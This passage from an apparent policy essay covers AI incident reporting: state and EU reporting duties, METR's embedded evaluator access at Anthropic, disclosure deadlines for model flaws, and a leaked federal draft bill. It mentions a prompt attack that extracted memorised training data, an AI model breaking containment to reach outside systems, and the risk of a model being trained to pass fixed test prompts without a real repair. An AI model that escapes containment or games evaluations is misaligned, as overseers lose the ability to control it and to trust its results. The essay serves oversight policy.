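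Wei and Heim favour collecting reports from many kinds of people when the evidence is scattered among them. After a pesticide poisoning, for example, a farm worker may know which chemical he used, a doctor may know his symptoms and a laboratory may have his blood test. AI agents that stray onto other people's websites similarly leave evidence in many places. Existing public databases of AI incidents often lack the information needed to learn from an event, and companies contribute little to them.

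They also warn that a regulator may avoid asking for reports that would make it look bad. The Atomic Energy Commission did something similar when it left its accident study in draft. Agencies without regulatory powers have less to fear from the reports, but they can't punish anyone for what the reports show.

The review describes options but doesn't test which ones make an industry safer. Wei and Heim deliberately selected the systems they reviewed, looked for good or common practice, and left out whistleblowing. Their framework doesn't cover cases where the official system has failed, which is when an insider's threat to go public could matter most.

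### Telling the regulator in confidence

A confidential report to the government could still leave the public unaware of an incident. California exempts incident reports from its public records act, so a journalist can't get one through a records request. The company can also truthfully say that it told the authorities, which may make a later news story less damaging.

A legal duty to report incidents strengthens an employee's position even before the company complies. Once the law requires a report, hiding the incident is illegal, so ordinary whistleblower laws can apply. Kodama and Chen explain that any California employee who reasonably believes her employer has broken SB 53 is protected when she tells a government agency, even if her job has nothing to do with risk. She has the same protection if the company has broken its own published safety framework. New York's RAISE Act may help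 employees less, since CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists it as one of the few frameworks without whistleblower protections.

An employee who knows about an incident her company hasn't reported can point out that somebody will eventually tell the state. The company can remove that danger by filing the report, without changing how it runs its models. California requires little beyond the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The EU code goes further by requiring the company to analyse the root cause, describe the corrective measures it took or recommends, and send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. A European report is therefore more likely to lead the company to fix the problem, if the AI Office reads it critically.

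The penalties also differ greatly. For a company with worldwide revenue of $10 billion, the maximum fine would be $300 million in Europe, against $1 million for one violation in California. If the company saw a 10% chance that someone would expose its failure to report, the expected fine would be at most $30 million in Europe and $100,000 in California. The Californian figure is too small to justify spending much on reform, although the company would presumably also fear the scandal. IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that an earlier federal proposal would have allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, so the maximum fine would have grown the longer a company failed to report.

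A report's effect then depends largely on what officials do with it, as it did when Congress dealt with the reactor accident study and NASA's pilot survey. A confidential report is a real threat to a company if the official who receives it will investigate, even if the press never sees it. If the official just files it away, the report is mainly useful as a dated record that the company knew about the problem.

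### Evaluators inside the company

An outside evaluator can know about incidents, see the evidence and still publish. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarizes a TechCrunch report.

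According to Anthropic, the terms let METR decide whether to publish its findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto publication. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories: customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. METR can publicly disagree with a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

Anthropic is creating three levels of access for outside evaluators, and only METR has the highest. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information than those at the lowest and can publish without Anthropic's permission, subject to redactions that they can dispute. Those at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of the company's August risk report, is at this level.

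Two of METR's exclusions could matter a good deal in an investigation. If Anthropic had lawyers direct its inquiry into an incident, as companies often do after data breaches, METR might be unable to read the most useful account of what happened. Architecture is also excluded, and it can affect safety directly, as the reports about Astra's reasoning suggested. A person familiar with the laboratories' past dealings told Reuters that information can be both a trade secret and relevant to a model's risks, which has led to disputes and redactions.

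Because METR has the right to complain about a redaction, Anthropic can't deny the existence of a passage it has asked METR to remove, the way the Atomic Energy Commission denied the existence of its accident study. Readers can also hold the omission against Anthropic.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently at large banks. Unlike those inspectors, who generally keep their findings confidential, METR can publish. But METR is there by invitation and uses Anthropic's equipment, whereas a bank can't send its inspectors away. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR would lose access to new evidence and perhaps to some existing evidence.

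This makes it hard for METR to use a threat like the chemical engineer's. METR could tell Anthropic that a report will criticize a practice unless the company changes it first, and Anthropic would have an incentive to agree if the change would hurt it less than the criticism would. But METR could not offer to omit the problem altogether without damaging its reputation as an independent evaluator. Much like Project Zero, it will publish anyway, and the target can only improve what the report says. Unlike METR, Project Zero doesn't need a vendor's permission to examine the vendor's software.

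Earlier that week, Reuters had reported on the negotiations over these terms, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR called for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. The publicity may have helped, but Anthropic had probably accepted most of the plan already, since it would be hard to arrange laptops and offices for six people in a few days.

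OpenAI has promised a similar scheme. METR and Redwood Research both worked on the Hugging Face investigation, but it isn't clear whether either has the same right to publish about OpenAI that METR has about Anthropic. Whatever the reason for Tomek Korbak's dismissal, other OpenAI employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator, and even good publication rights wouldn't help METR much if nobody told it which logs to read.

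### Deadlines for flaws in AI models

Outsiders can look for flaws in a released model without being invited, and they could try to copy Project Zero's deadlines. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) makes three proposals for reporting such flaws. Researchers would use a standard report form and follow agreed rules when testing. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to every company the flaw affects.

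The legal promise protects researchers' freedom to publish. A developer's terms of use may forbid the tests that reveal a flaw, so a researcher who reports one may be admitting that she broke the terms. A standard form improves the evidence in a report, because the developer can check the flaw more easily when given the exact model, settings and prompts.

Researchers have given an AI company a disclosure deadline like those used for software flaws. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it print text memorized in training, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published the finding 90 days later, on 28 November, in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*.

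The case also shows why it is hard to say when a model has been fixed. A company can block requests to repeat a word forever, but the memorized text is still in the model and another prompt may extract it. Removing the text could require new training, which may take longer than 90 days and introduce other problems. Software patches can fail too, but engineers can usually find the faulty code, whereas nobody may know which part of a model causes a behaviour.

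It may also be unclear who should fix a flaw. Suppose a shop builds a customer service agent on another company's model, and the agent reveals customers' addresses. The model's developer could train it to refuse, or the shop could stop giving it the addresses. Each can reasonably tell the researcher to set a deadline for the other. If the same prompt works on five companies' models, a deadline based on how quickly the fastest company can fix its model would leave the slowest company's users exposed. The shared infrastructure that Longpre and colleagues propose would at least inform all five companies, though it couldn't make them agree on a date.

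Reported behaviour can also be hard to reproduce because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If a dangerous answer appears in 1% of runs, a developer that tries the prompt 100 times has a 37% chance of never seeing it (0.99^100), and may honestly reply that the report is wrong. The developer would need 299 runs without the answer to be 95% confident that a repair had brought the rate below 1%. Agents are even harder to test because their behaviour can depend on hours of earlier work or on other agents.

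A researcher could reduce these disputes by demanding a result that both sides can measure, such as no more than one dangerous answer in 1,000 runs of an agreed set of prompts. But the developer could then train the model to pass those prompts without fixing the wider problem, much as surgeons improved their scores by avoiding sick patients. She might do better to demand a change of practice, such as never running an agent with its monitoring off. Deciding whether monitoring is on requires no special theory of the model. An outsider can't check this herself, but an evaluator with METR's access probably could.

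### The leaked federal bill

A proposed federal law could change which governments receive incident reports. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill, and Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was circulating a draft among lawmakers, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, examined a 37-page copy of the draft that spread on LinkedIn three days later. It was last edited on 29 September and had no sponsor or bill number. Its findings section was empty, and it listed three alternative titles. Anthropic's name does not appear in it, and Rijo could not confirm who wrote it. The attribution to Anthropic is nevertheless sound, because Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, described the leaked draft as a translation of its policy proposals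 into legislative language. His statement is reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

Anthropic's draft bill would stop states from imposing their own incident-reporting rules on AI developers. Developers would instead report critical safety incidents to the US Department of Commerce, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, which cites Politico. The bill would also override state rules on public risk disclosures and outside audits. It would leave whistleblower laws to the states, according to Cimino, and add federal whistleblower protections.

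Critics objected that Anthropic was offering too little in exchange. One reader of the draft said it would replace almost all of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, in a reaction collected in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. New York legislator Alex Bores called it weaker than existing state laws on several points, including how quickly companies must report. In June, Anthropic had urged Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal one, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026).

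Cimino says the draft requires a report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems, which is what happened at Hugging Face. thezvi argues that the Hugging Face attack would not have triggered anything under the draft, because it fell short of $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths. That criticism seems to go too far, because the threshold applies separately, to asking a court to block a model. If Cimino is right, the draft covers some near misses that SB 53 leaves out, even though it would abolish California's own reporting duty.

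Anthropic promised changes within days. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company called its wording on state laws "not precise enough". But the revisions Cimino described would leave states more room to set standards for evaluators and to regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. He defended a single national standard for incident reporting, and said only that Anthropic was considering stricter federal requirements. The response followed an actual disclosure, with no known threat beforehand. Anthropic had also sent the draft to congressional offices for comment, so it might have revised some of the wording anyway.

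Replacing several recipients of incident reports with one would probably make it easier to keep an incident secret. Suppose California, New York and the EU each have an independent 10% chance of letting a reported incident become public. The chance that at least one does is 27%. If the Department of Commerce replaced the two states and also had a 10% chance, the overall chance would fall to 19%. But a single federal office might have more experts than two state offices and be better at getting problems fixed.

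As of 5 November, Anthropic's draft bill was still an early, private proposal, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Its main rival, the FRONTIER Act, is further along, because Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in the House in July. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Trahan's office, counts theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident, even if no one is hurt.

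The FRONTIER Act would originally also have barred states from adding new incident-reporting duties. On 19 November Trahan released an outline, but not the full text, of a revision that would let stronger state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats, who have mostly resisted weakening state safeguards, won both houses of Congress in November. California's and New York's reporting rules therefore look less likely to be overridden by federal law than they did when Anthropic's draft leaked.
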